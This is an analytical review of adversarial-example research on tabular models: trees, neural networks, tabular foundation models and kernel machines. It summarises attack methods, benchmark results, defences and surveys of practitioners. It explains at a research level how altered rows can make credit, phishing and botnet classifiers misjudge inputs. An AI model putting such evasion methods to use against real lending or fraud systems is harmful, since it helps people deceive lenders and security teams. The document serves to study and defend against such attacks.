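A decision tree that splits on income at 40,000 euros might output 0.2 for an applicant who earns 38,000 euros. The output is still 0.2 at 38,001 euros, so the slope there is zero, as it is at every income except 40,000 euros, where the output jumps and has no slope. Because the gradient is zero, the fast gradient sign method returns the original row, even though 2,000 euros more would change the prediction. An ensemble adds up many such trees, which creates more steps but leaves the output flat between them.

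A zero gradient can therefore make a fragile model look robust. This also happens with attacks that estimate the gradient by making tiny changes to the input and watching the output. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a tree model scored 0.977 for robustness against one such attack, ZOO. Retraining on adversarial examples should have made the model more robust, but its score fell to 0.928. The paper attributes the drop to a smoother surface, which let ZOO estimate a useful gradient.

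Attackers can target tree-based models by creating adversarial rows on a substitute model, but this makes the attack much weaker. Mathov and colleagues created rows using a neural network, and only 14% to 38% of them also fooled three kinds of tree model. The share rose to between 30% and 61% when they chose columns by their importance in the target tree model, which requires knowledge of that model.

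An attack can also measure something smoother than the model's output. Chen and colleagues used an attack by Cheng and others that fixes a direction and finds, by binary search, how far a row must move in that direction before its label changes. This distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, even though the output jumps, so the attack can improve the direction step by step using only predicted labels.

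### Exact search over tree ensembles

The flat surface also helps the attacker. Every row within a flat region gets the same answer, so the attacker only has to consider the nearest point of each region, and the number of regions is finite. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) used this property to find the smallest change that fools an ensemble.

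Suppose a lender adds the outputs of two trees and approves anyone whose total is at least zero. The first tree gives −1 for an income below 40,000 euros and +1 otherwise. The second gives −0.5 for less than two years in the current job and +0.5 otherwise, so there are only four combinations to check. An applicant with an income of 38,000 euros and one year in the job scores −1.5. Reaching two years in the job would raise the score only to −0.5, while raising income to 40,000 euros would bring it to +0.5, enough for approval.

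With hundreds of trees there are far too many combinations to list, so Kantchelian and colleagues translated the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form that existing software can solve. One set of variables represents whether each split condition is true, and another represents which leaf (end point) of each tree is active. Constraints keep these variables consistent. For example, an income below 40,000 euros must also be below 60,000, and each tree must have exactly one active leaf. Another constraint requires the leaf values to add up to a score that gives the wrong label. The solver then finds the row closest to the original that satisfies all the constraints. It can handle many more constraints, so it could in principle also enforce some of the rules between columns.

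Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding some input to which a tree ensemble assigns a given label is NP-complete, so their exact attack may be impractical on very large ensembles. It ran in acceptable time on the models they tested, however. It also provides more information than a gradient attack because it finds the smallest change that succeeds. If that change is larger than the attacker's budget, the model is provably safe for that row.

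The group used the method to compare several types of model on handwritten digits. Tree ensembles were about as accurate as the others but consistently the easiest to fool, even compared with a neural network. This refutes the idea that a model without gradients is naturally safe, but it is weaker evidence about loan models, because an image has hundreds of interchangeable pixels, while a loan table has a few dozen columns, many of them hard to change.

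### Training trees to resist attacks

Researchers also applied adversarial training to tree models early. Kantchelian and colleagues developed a faster, approximate attack and used it to generate more than 11 million altered digit images, which they added to the training data while building a boosted tree model. The model became much harder to fool without losing accuracy. Chen and colleagues later pointed out that the training had made the model more resistant to changes in a few pixels but easier to fool with small changes spread over many.

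Chen and colleagues changed how a tree's splits are chosen during training. Normally, training picks the column and threshold that best separate the labels. Their method assumes an attacker can move every value by up to ε, and picks the split with the best worst-case result. Only rows within ε of a threshold can cross it, but trying every way of distributing them between the two sides would take exponential time, so the method uses an approximation.

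In the paper's ten-point example, the ordinary split classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to the line that an attacker can make every prediction wrong. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but no attack within the budget can reduce that number. The method works with XGBoost and other standard tree software. It scales every column from 0 to 1 and allows the same ε for each, so it has the same problem of comparing income with age.

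Work on both attack and defence has continued. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) examines how much computation it takes to train robust trees, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) develops a symbolic way to measure how strongly an ensemble reacts to changes. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* takes a simpler approach for security data. It creates altered rows with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, adds one for every four original rows, and retrains the model. For XGBoost on network traffic, the robustness score rose by 0.075 against Square Attack and by 0.045 and 0.081 against two attacks not used in training, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to recognise one attack.

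### Trees and neural networks today

The tree problem matters more if people often need trees. Chen and colleagues report that 17 of the 29 winning solutions described in 2015 on the blog of Kaggle, a data science competition site, used XGBoost. In the 2020 experiments by Mathov and colleagues, boosted trees still made the best predictions on all three datasets, though by small margins. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trees scored 0.75 on loan applications and 0.91 on intensive-care patients, compared with 0.73 and 0.88 for the neural network.

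By 2024, Simonetto and colleagues had reported that five leading neural networks matched XGBoost on their four datasets. They had a reason to stress this result because they were presenting an attack on neural networks, and four datasets are too few to show that it holds generally. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, describe another type of model, the recursive feature machine, as state of the art for some tabular tasks. It predicts by comparing a new row with the training rows, and it learns which columns matter for the comparison. It has gradients, and the group used CaFA to attack it. The best model now seems to depend on the table, and trees are no longer the automatic choice.

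Tabular foundation models weaken the obstacle further because they are neural networks, so an attacker with white-box access can compute how the output responds to each column of the row. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to them, with the same penalties and repair step as before. An attacker might also use one as a substitute for a tree model without having to train a network. The attacker must still satisfy the column rules, which come from the data and don't depend on the model.

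### Obstacle or invitation

These problems have probably discouraged some researchers. A first experiment on photographs usually works, but a standard image attack run on a loan table may produce no valid rows, and on a tree model it may not change anything.

But an unsolved technical problem can also attract researchers, as the missing gradient did in image research. Chen and colleagues recount that many proposed defences for neural networks worked by obscuring the gradient, and that an attack designed to get around this soon overcame them. Tree-based models posed a similar problem, and the exact search of Kantchelian and colleagues was a cleaner solution. It appeared only a year after the fast gradient sign method, when few people were working on adversarial images either.

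Researchers could also have studied attacks on neural networks trained on tables from the start, because these networks have the gradients that trees lack. Work on trees did not always use tables either. Kantchelian and colleagues compared their models on handwritten digits, and Chen and colleagues illustrated their defence with digits and pictures of clothing. Both groups had found ways around the missing gradient but still used images for their examples, which suggests that convenience mattered more.

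The rules between columns are a better explanation, because they add work for every new dataset. But the timing makes them less likely to be the main cause. Since December 2021 researchers have had a public method that needs only a list of rules, yet the number of new attacks on tables levelled off at about that time. Hand-written rules also give researchers more to publish, since each new application needs its own list and can justify its own attack. That would produce many small studies that are hard to compare, much like the 53 papers in 46 venues that Dyrmishi and colleagues found.

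## Controlled experiments: how vulnerable tabular models are

Experiments since 2024 mostly contradict the idea that tabular models are hard to fool, which would have given researchers a good reason to study images instead. The results vary widely, however. Under attack, the accuracy of some networks fell to zero, while others lost almost none. Some of this range reflects real differences between models and datasets, and some reflects how researchers scored the results.

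### Five datasets and five neural networks

The largest experiment is *Tabular Bench*, a 2024 benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues. It uses the only five suitable public datasets the group could find. It has no multiclass problems because the group knew of no public multiclass data with column rules. The five datasets also needed preparation. For example, the Lending Club loan data have 151 raw columns and no standard processed version. Many versions posted online leak the outcome into the columns, which makes prediction trivial, so the group built its own columns.

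It trained five types of neural network on each dataset, with and without adversarial training, and with either no extra data or one of six kinds of artificial rows, for a total of 70 combinations per dataset. XGBoost predicted slightly better than any of the networks on four of the five datasets. The attack was CAA, which runs a gradient search and then a genetic search, and keeps to the column rules. Its L2 budget was 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five networks after ordinary training.

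| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Class under attack | Correct before attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | Botnet connections (0.7% of rows) | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Lending Club loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | Unpaid loans (20%) | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | Malicious files (54.5%) | 93.0–99.0% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 63 | Phishing addresses (50%) | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
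| Intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | Deaths (8.6%) | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–63.8% |

On the loan data, TabTransformer, a network that uses the attention mechanism from language models, fell from 69.5% to 7.9% under attack. After adversarial training, it scored 73.9% on unaltered loans and 70.3% under attack. On the malware data, no network lost more than two percentage points under attack, with or without adversarial training.

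Simonetto and colleagues suggest that the malware data are hard to attack because they have so many columns and each rule involves most of them. That may be right, but a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. For example, some of the group's earlier botnet detectors looked robust until the genetic search ran for longer.

Accuracy on unaltered data did not predict robustness. On the botnet data, TabNet's accuracy fell from 96.0% to zero under attack, while that of another network, STG, stayed at 95.3%. STG learns to switch off columns it doesn't need, which may leave an attacker fewer columns to exploit. But RLN, which also favours sparse connections, fell to zero on the loan data, so sparsity alone can't explain robustness.

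### What the accuracy figures measure

The percentages in the table are recall, not overall accuracy. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only the class that someone would want to disguise, such as unpaid loans, and reported the share of that class that the network still caught. Recall suits unbalanced data because a model that predicts repayment for everyone is right on 80% of the loans but never catches a default.

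Recall has the opposite weakness. A model that flags every loan has perfect recall, and no attack can lower that recall. One TabNet model in the benchmark did this after adversarial training with synthetic rows. It scored 100% with and without an attack, but classified only 20% of loans correctly. The phishing data show a milder version of the problem. Adversarial training raised TabNet's score under attack from 11.0% to 91.8%, but the benchmark's precision and recall figures imply that the trained model also flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses.

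TabTransformer's recovery on the loans is more convincing. The same kind of calculation shows that adversarial training raised the share of good borrowers it wrongly flagged from about 38% to 45%. This harms those borrowers, but the increase is much too small to explain the recovery from 7.9% to 70.3%. The network also ranked loans by risk almost as well as before, scoring 0.711 instead of 0.717 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing.

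Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robustness in every case, but their results include exceptions. On the loan data, STG's score under attack fell from 53.6% to 12.1% because the training had cut its recall on unaltered loans from 66.4% to 15.6%. After the same training, TabNet flagged no loans at all.

### What to do with impossible rows

In *Tabular Bench*, attacks that ignore column rules make models look safer than they are. Against such an attack, TabTransformer kept its full 69.5% accuracy on the loan data. On the phishing data it kept 82.5%, compared with 8.9% when the attack obeyed the rules. This happens because the benchmark counts an altered row that breaks a rule as a failed attack and restores the original. For loan models with ordinary training, results under the two kinds of attack had a correlation of only 0.15, so a bank that chose a model by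 testing it with attacks that ignore the rules could easily choose a fragile one.

In November 2026, Silva and colleagues concluded the opposite, that ignoring the rules makes models look more vulnerable. They used their tool AURORA to test CatBoost, a package for gradient-boosted trees, on network traffic. They kept only four columns, two numeric and two categorical, and the model classified 99.3% of 1,000 sampled rows correctly. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack from image research, then changed the model's classification of 81.8% of the rows. Many of the altered rows were nonsense, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. When AURORA discounted implausible rows, the attack's success rate fell from 81.8% to 0.12%.

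The two findings are compatible because they depend on how researchers count invalid rows. Rule-blind attacks exaggerate a model's vulnerability if invalid rows count as successes, and its safety if they count as failures. AURORA's results show both errors. After the discount, the rule-blind attacks gave CatBoost a robustness score of 83 out of 100, which the tool labels "very robust". But A2PM, an attack designed to keep rows valid, cut the model's accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3% with a typical change about the size of one switch between categories. The model's worst-case score across the attacks suited to tables was 13.

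Discounting removes false successes but can't supply the valid attacks that an unsuitable method missed. Silva and colleagues warn that a user who tests a model with the wrong attacks may wrongly think it robust. Their standard score has a related problem because it averages over all the attacks. CatBoost scored 65 partly because the average included ZOO, which did not fool it on a single row, even though a real attacker would use A2PM instead.

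### Trees and foundation models

CatBoost was only one model on one small table. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* compares two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with XGBoost, a random forest and the five networks from *Tabular Bench*. Each foundation model received at most 10,000 example rows as input, called its context. Neither foundation model accepts more than 500 columns, so the comparison excludes the botnet and malware data. The attacker knew the models' weights and their context, and ran CAA with the same budget as before. Each entry gives recall before and under attack.

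| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% → 5.6% | 93.6% → 8.3% | 75.5% → 46.0% |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
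| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

The paper concludes that foundation models are "significantly more vulnerable than specialised models". This is true when they are compared with STG, the most robust network, but not in general. On the loan data, both foundation models were more robust than four of the five networks and about as robust as XGBoost.

The tree results again show that lacking a gradient gives a model little protection. They may understate how vulnerable trees are, because only CAA's genetic stage works on them. The random forest caught 27.5% of the bad loans under direct attack, but only 6.5% when the researchers gave it rows made to fool VIME, one of the neural networks. The direct attack had therefore missed many rows that could fool the forest. On the loan data, rows made for VIME also reduced XGBoost's performance as much as a direct attack did.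 This worked less well on phishing, where the most effective rows made for another model left XGBoost at 46.6%, compared with 16.3% under direct attack.

Giving the attack more computation also lowered the scores. On the phishing dataset, the foundation models' scores fell by more than half when the genetic search ran for 200 generations instead of 50. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits on robustness to an attacker who can keep searching.

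The attack was less effective when the attacker knew less. On the loan data, an attacker with a copy of TabPFNv2 and its exact context reduced recall to 9.2%. Recall fell only to 32.6% when the attacker had 10,000 rows drawn from the same training data, and to 46.0% with a tenth of the real context. The attacker's knowledge mattered far less on the intensive-care data, where a tenth of the context was enough to reduce recall to 36.9%.

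### Kernel machines

Yadav and colleagues asked in November 2026 whether some kinds of model are naturally harder to attack than neural networks. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new row x with each training row xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where K measures similarity and the weights αᵢ come from training. The group tested the recursive feature machine and a simpler version, kernel ridge regression. On images, kernel machines were more robust than ordinary neural networks, in some cases by 40 percentage points or more.

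Results on tabular data are less clear. Yadav and colleagues attacked three datasets with CaFA, which learns rules about the columns from the data and repairs altered rows to fit those rules. Each entry gives accuracy on unaltered rows, followed by accuracy after attacks with L∞ budgets of 0.01 and 0.075.

| Dataset | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
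| Phishing | 94.8% → 42.0% → 31.5% | 92.6% → 31.1% → 32.2% | 95.2% → 63.5% → 41.8% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8% → 84.3% → 64.6% | 89.7% → 85.7% → 85.9% | 89.7% → 75.0% → 70.8% |
| Adult (income) | 84.3% → 64.2% → 60.0% | 72.4% → 51.2% → 40.0% | 80.8% → 38.0% → 30.4% |

In summary, Yadav and colleagues say kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on two datasets and less robust on Adult. But the recursive feature machine did best on phishing, while kernel ridge regression did best on bank marketing. In both cases, the other kernel machine did worse than the neural network at the smallest budget, so someone choosing a model for a new table would not know which to pick. The group does not yet have an explanation for the Adult result.

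The scoring also makes the comparison uncertain. Yadav and colleagues counted only altered rows that satisfied the mined rules, so each model's score may be based on a different set of rows. On the bank marketing data, the neural network's accuracy before the repair step was 90.3% under the smallest attack, higher than its 87.8% on unaltered data. A working attack shouldn't raise accuracy, so the two figures most likely cover different rows.

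A gradient attack may also have missed weaknesses. On one set of images, a gradient attack left a related kernel model at 84.6% accuracy, while a black-box attack with the same budget cut it to 30.1%. Yadav and colleagues ran that check on images, but on tables they used only CaFA, which relies on gradients. The main part of their study covers five image datasets, and a single set of results for the tables is in an appendix.

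### Attacks that succeed but stand out

*TabAttackBench* tests whether attacks on tabular data can succeed without leaving obvious traces. It applies five attacks designed for images, plus random noise as a baseline, to logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers. It uses 11 datasets, eight of them entirely numeric.

FGSM and its two iterative variants, BIM and PGD, succeeded most consistently, but on the Adult data nearly all the rows they altered were statistical outliers. On the same data, DeepFool produced outliers in 20% to 46% of cases, and the Carlini and Wagner attack in 14% to 34%. The Carlini and Wagner attack often failed to change the model's prediction. DeepFool had the best overall balance between changing predictions and avoiding outliers.

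Two details weaken this ranking. The success rate includes rows the model already misclassified, so against logistic regression on one physics dataset it is 36% before any attack. The benchmark also combines its four measures of imperceptibility with a harmonic mean, which the smallest value dominates. Lower values are better, so an attack that changes every column of a row and moves it far outside the data can still score well if one of the four measures is close to zero.

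The distances are also hard to reconcile with the stated budget. On a dataset with five columns, an L∞ budget of 0.3 limits the L2 distance to 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67, but the reported average for PGD against logistic regression is 1.27. Some attacks apparently made larger changes than the stated settings allowed, which would make them look more conspicuous.

The benchmark also shows how a badly tuned attack can make a model look robust. BIM became less successful against one of the transformers as its budget grew, and on one dataset its success rate fell from 100% to about 40%. The researchers suspected that its steps were overshooting, so they made the steps smaller and doubled their number. The success rate then stayed high at every budget.

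### Which image defences carry over

Adversarial training is the defence that transfers best to tabular data, but its benefits vary by model. On the loan dataset, it raised RLN's accuracy under attack from zero to 63.0%, but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%, and STG and TabNet got worse. Simonetto and colleagues tested only defences built on adversarial training and extra data, because attackers who know about other defences have usually found ways around them.

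CutMix, another idea from image research, works surprisingly well on tables. The original method pastes a patch of one photograph into another. For tables, Simonetto and colleagues made each new row by taking half of its columns from one row and half from another of the same class. The new row may well combine one loan's instalment with another loan's details. Even so, CutMix with adversarial training gave the most robust model in seven of 20 pairings of network and dataset, more than any of the elaborate generators.

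Whether synthetic data help depends on the dataset. On the phishing dataset, synthetic rows from one generator raised TabNet's result under attack from 11.0% to 89.1% without adversarial training, but lowered its overall accuracy from 94.6% to 86.1%. On the loan dataset, no kind of synthetic data raised TabTransformer's result under attack above 10.1% without adversarial training.

Foundation models need a different approach. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* first adapted ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts a model's weights. This helped little, and in one case reduced TabICL's result on the loans from 10.2% to 4.3%. The paper then kept the weights fixed and changed the context instead. Its method divides the example rows into five parts, attacks one part while the other four serve as context, and replaces the attacked part with the altered rows and their correct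 labels. It does this for each part in turn and repeats the cycle up to 20 times. Each attack starts from the original row, so changes do not accumulate.

| Model and data | No defence | Adjusted weights | Adjusted context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
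| TabICL, phishing | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Overall accuracy on unaltered data fell by at most about two percentage points. The best networks with adversarial training still did better on each dataset. For example, TabTransformer scored 69.9% on the loan data.

The defence was much less effective when the researchers trained it against only CAA's gradient stage. TabPFNv2 then kept 94.7% on phishing against that stage but only 25.9% against the full attack, almost the same as with no defence. Image defences can also look strong simply because they were tested against a weak attack.

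### Why the studies disagree

Chance is probably not the main reason the studies' results differ. *Tabular Bench* and the foundation-model study share datasets, networks and attack settings, and their results for the same undefended network differ by less than 2.5 points. The other studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| Study | Models | Attack budget | Rules between columns | Invalid rows |
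|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tabular Bench* | Five neural networks | L2 norm, 0.5 | Written by hand | Count as failed attacks |
| *TabAttackBench* | Logistic regression, three neural networks | L∞ norm, 0.3 for three of the attacks | None | Not checked |
| Foundation-model study | Two foundation models, two tree models, five neural networks | L2 norm, 0.5 | Written by hand | Count as failed attacks |
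| Yadav and colleagues | Two kernel machines, one neural network | L∞ norm, 0.01 to 0.075 | Mined from data | Left out of the score |
| Silva and colleagues | CatBoost | No fixed limit | None; only values and categories | Count for less |

Results differ on how vulnerable transformers are. *TabAttackBench* found them somewhat harder to attack than logistic regression and a plain network, especially on Adult, but *Tabular Bench* found TabTransformer the most fragile network on phishing. Part of the difference comes from the comparison groups. *TabAttackBench* compared transformers with simple models, while *Tabular Bench* compared TabTransformer with other specialised networks, including the unusually robust STG. The attacks also differed, and a network that resists a few gradient steps may still fail against a long genetic search.

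The effect of the attack budget is less predictable. For the foundation models, doubling the budget from 0.5 to 1.0 barely changed the results on the loan and phishing datasets but lowered them further on the intensive care dataset, so no single correction would make results from different budgets comparable. Comparisons within one study are the most reliable. Across the studies, the only finding that holds for every type of model is that at least one attack seriously reduced its performance on at least one dataset.

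### From altered rows to real attacks

None of these experiments involved a live system, and some of the attacks would be hard to carry out against one. In *Tabular Bench*, the genetic stage of CAA runs for 100 generations and tries 100 new rows in each, so disguising one loan can take about 10,000 queries, and a lender would probably notice that many applications. An attacker could instead prepare the row on a copy of the model, but would need similar data to build the copy, and such an attack can be much less effective, as the TabPFNv2 results show.

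An attacker would also have to make the altered row true in the real world, or at least get the system to accept it. The foundation-model study makes a doubtful argument that attacks on its three datasets can count as real-world attacks because the columns describe things directly. The phishing data include a site's page rank and whether Google has indexed it, which a criminal can influence only indirectly. In the intensive-care data, the attack makes a patient who will die look likely to survive, and it is hard to see who would gain from that. The loan data contain only loans that Lending Club had approved, so they leave out rejected applicants, some of whom would have had the strongest reason to cheat. Silva and colleagues likewise did not test whether an intruder's connection could switch to another protocol and still carry out the attack.

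The experiments show that tabular models are vulnerable, so researchers can't justify studying them less on the grounds that they are robust. But vulnerability alone doesn't show that researchers should study them more. If nobody can exploit the weakness outside a laboratory, a small literature may be reasonable.

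## Surveys of practitioners: what industry uses and protects

Laboratory experiments can't show how many companies depend on tabular models or whether the people who run those models worry about attacks, but several groups have asked practitioners. The answers suggest that tabular data is common in industry, at least in finance, and that few companies defend any of their models against adversarial examples. They provide much less evidence about whether companies need such defenses.

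### Models in use at financial firms

The best figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks, by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI uses that firms reported. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, came second with 10%, followed closely by random forests and decision trees.

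These figures are for types of model, but companies use gradient-boosted trees mostly on tables, so probably about a third of the reported uses involved tables, even before counting random forests and linear models. Foundation models, which mostly work with text, made up 17% of uses, so the share for tables could be as high as 83%. The categories are rough, though. Nearly all foundation models are transformers, yet transformers have a smaller share than foundation models, perhaps because some firms listed the models they buy under "third-party or proprietary".

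Firms also rated how much each use mattered to the business. They gave the highest rating to 16% of all uses but 12% of those involving foundation models, which implies that foundation models made up about 13% of the most important uses. The highest ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. Retail banking, which includes lending, accounted for 11% of all uses. A third of firms used AI to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to do so within three years. Large banks heavily influence the shares of uses because the median large UK bank reported 39 uses, compared with nine for the median firm.

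Tabular data probably accounts for a smaller share of AI uses in finance than in 2024, though that doesn't mean banks have stopped using their fraud models. The regulators published a new edition of their survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. Adoption had risen from 75% of firms to 86%, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) reports that 52% of financial firms worldwide were experimenting with AI agents and that software engineering was the most mature use of AI.

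### Input sizes and attacker access

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared academic assumptions with the answers of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Grosse and colleagues recruited the participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and excluded people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. Participants were unpaid, and 70 left some questions blank.

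The group asked how many features each input had, but not what kind of data it was. About 27% of respondents reported 10 to 100 features, and 26% reported 100 to 1,000. Hardly any images fit the lower range, since even MNIST digits have 784 pixels. Most respondents in that range probably worked with tables or short series such as sensor readings. The upper range could include tables or very small images.

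Grosse and colleagues conclude that datasets in practice often have fewer features than those in security research. Inputs as large as the photographs in ImageNet were rare. One of the two most common combinations, reported by 9.6% of respondents, was 10 to 100 features with at least 100,000 training examples. They write that they know of no in-depth study of data with few features and many examples. But the Lending Club loan table fits that description, and Simonetto and colleagues had attacked a version of it in 2021, so even specialists in AI security had apparently overlooked some of the work on tables.

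Researchers also tend to assume attackers have too much access. Only 4.1% of respondents said outsiders could both submit inputs and see inside the model, as a white-box attack requires. For black-box attacks, the number of queries matters, so the table compares the queries respondents allowed over a model's lifetime with those that 11 published attacks needed.

| Queries open to outsiders | Respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
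|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few companies set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need, though the attacks would also work at companies with higher limits. Attacks on tables can need far more queries. The genetic search in *Tabular Bench* may use about 10,000 to disguise one loan, and between 17% and 24% of respondents would allow that many.

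These figures may understate access to credit models. Grosse and colleagues grouped a company's clients with its employees and treated only the general public as outsiders. A bank's data scientist could reasonably answer that no outsider can query the lending model, even though any applicant can fill in the form and receive a decision.

The survey also supports the view that tables are harder for outsiders to study. About 38% of respondents worked with an expert in the subject of their data, such as a doctor, and another 4% wanted one but had none available. Academics need the same help to judge which altered rows are plausible.

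### How practitioners rank attacks

In the earliest of these surveys, practitioners were much less concerned about attacks on models than about ordinary hacking. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a Microsoft study, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Only five organisations had a working knowledge of the subject, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.

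Ten organisations said that poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, would hurt them most. Six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. Each could name only one attack, so the other 26 may still have cared about adversarial examples. The counts are slightly unreliable, because the answers from 28 organisations add up to 29, and the paper gives the number lacking the right tools as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another.

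*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found a similar order. Poisoning worried them most, but it was the first attack on the questionnaire, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that respondents tired as they went on. Half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was unlikely, while 17% thought it was likely.

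About 17% also said that someone had already got around one of their systems, but few of their descriptions clearly involved adversarial machine learning. Three described evasion. Two of these cases were image errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate, and the third involved users who spammed a job-search system.

This survey asked what kind of input people mainly used, but it didn't list tables. The options were images, video, audio, text, network traffic, social media data, and files or source code. Someone who worked on loan records had to choose "other". The paper doesn't report the answers, so it doesn't show how common tables are.

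More recent figures look different but are hard to interpret. In the global finance survey, 48% of respondents named "adversarial AI" as a top concern. Cambridge Judge Business School mentions this result alongside the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, so many respondents may have meant criminals who use AI rather than altered inputs to a credit model.

### Why companies lack defences

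Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, looked for reasons in 21 interviews. They recruited data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Judging by the job descriptions, at least eight worked on tasks that normally use tables, such as forecasting sales or valuing property. Only four or five worked mainly with documents, images or recordings. The sample is too small to give a rate for industry, but its mix of data is very different from that in the security papers Apruzzese and colleagues collected, most of which used images.

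Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. University courses, online programmes and company training rarely covered the subject, and clients didn't ask for it. Several participants regarded security and machine learning as separate fields. Those who tried to learn more relied on research papers, which they found difficult to understand and even more difficult to apply.

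Participants also had little basis for judging their own risk. Only one tested models for adversarial weaknesses before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks. Some tracked accuracy, which might reveal a large disruption but would probably miss a few altered inputs. A black-box attacker needs only a model's public interface, but one participant, whose company offered its models to customers over the internet, believed that adversarial examples required access to the company's internal systems.

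Even informed staff faced obstacles within their companies. Usually nobody was responsible for protecting the model, and data scientists seldom spoke to the security team. Deadlines and budgets left no time or money for the work. One participant said that a bank would not accept a defence that reduced accuracy, because errors cost it money. Several wanted defences built into the software they already used, but none knew of any such tool, although IBM's toolbox had offered an interface to XGBoost for years.

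Mink and colleagues looked for barriers to defences, which assumes that companies ought to have them. A company might also have no defences because it weighed the threat and decided to spend its money elsewhere. The interviews are convincing mainly because so few participants described making such a decision.

### Who answered

People interested in a subject are more likely to complete a survey about it. For their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues recruited partly among users of IBM's toolbox for testing attacks, who are bound to know more about the subject than most. Nine people they contacted declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to their work. Both probably made practitioners look more aware and worried than they are. Secrecy may have had the opposite effect, since one person declined because of confidentiality and companies that have been attacked have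 the most reason to keep their staff quiet.

A larger sample doesn't remove these biases. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6% for their 271 respondents, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited through contacts and online groups. Only about 13 respondents worked in finance and insurance, too few to say much about lenders.

Healthcare is better represented, with about 42 people in that sample, 18 in the 2022 survey, and five of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed. But none of the three studies reports which models or types of data the healthcare staff used. The British figures on tree models may not hold for hospitals.

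Survey respondents, such as a fraud analyst at a bank, may also not know whether anyone has tested their firm's model against an attack, because an outside supplier may have provided it. In the 2026 British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24% of firms said they knew suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

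### Low risk, or nobody looking

Practitioners may show little concern because attacks are rare and hard to carry out, or because nobody at their company has checked. A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence for the first explanation unless staff would notice an attack. If they notice each one independently with probability d, the chance that they report none after k attacks is

(1 − d)ᵏ.

If d is 5%, a company that suffers 20 attacks has a 36% chance of noticing none of them. If d is 90%, the chance of missing both of two attacks is 1%. A company could estimate d by submitting altered applications to its own system without warning the staff and counting how many they catch.

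The following questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

| Question | Answer if the risk is low | Answer if nobody has looked |
|---|---|---|
| Have you attacked your own model? | Yes, and realistic changes failed or cost too much | No |
| How many staged attacks did staff notice? | Most of them | Few, or the company never tried |
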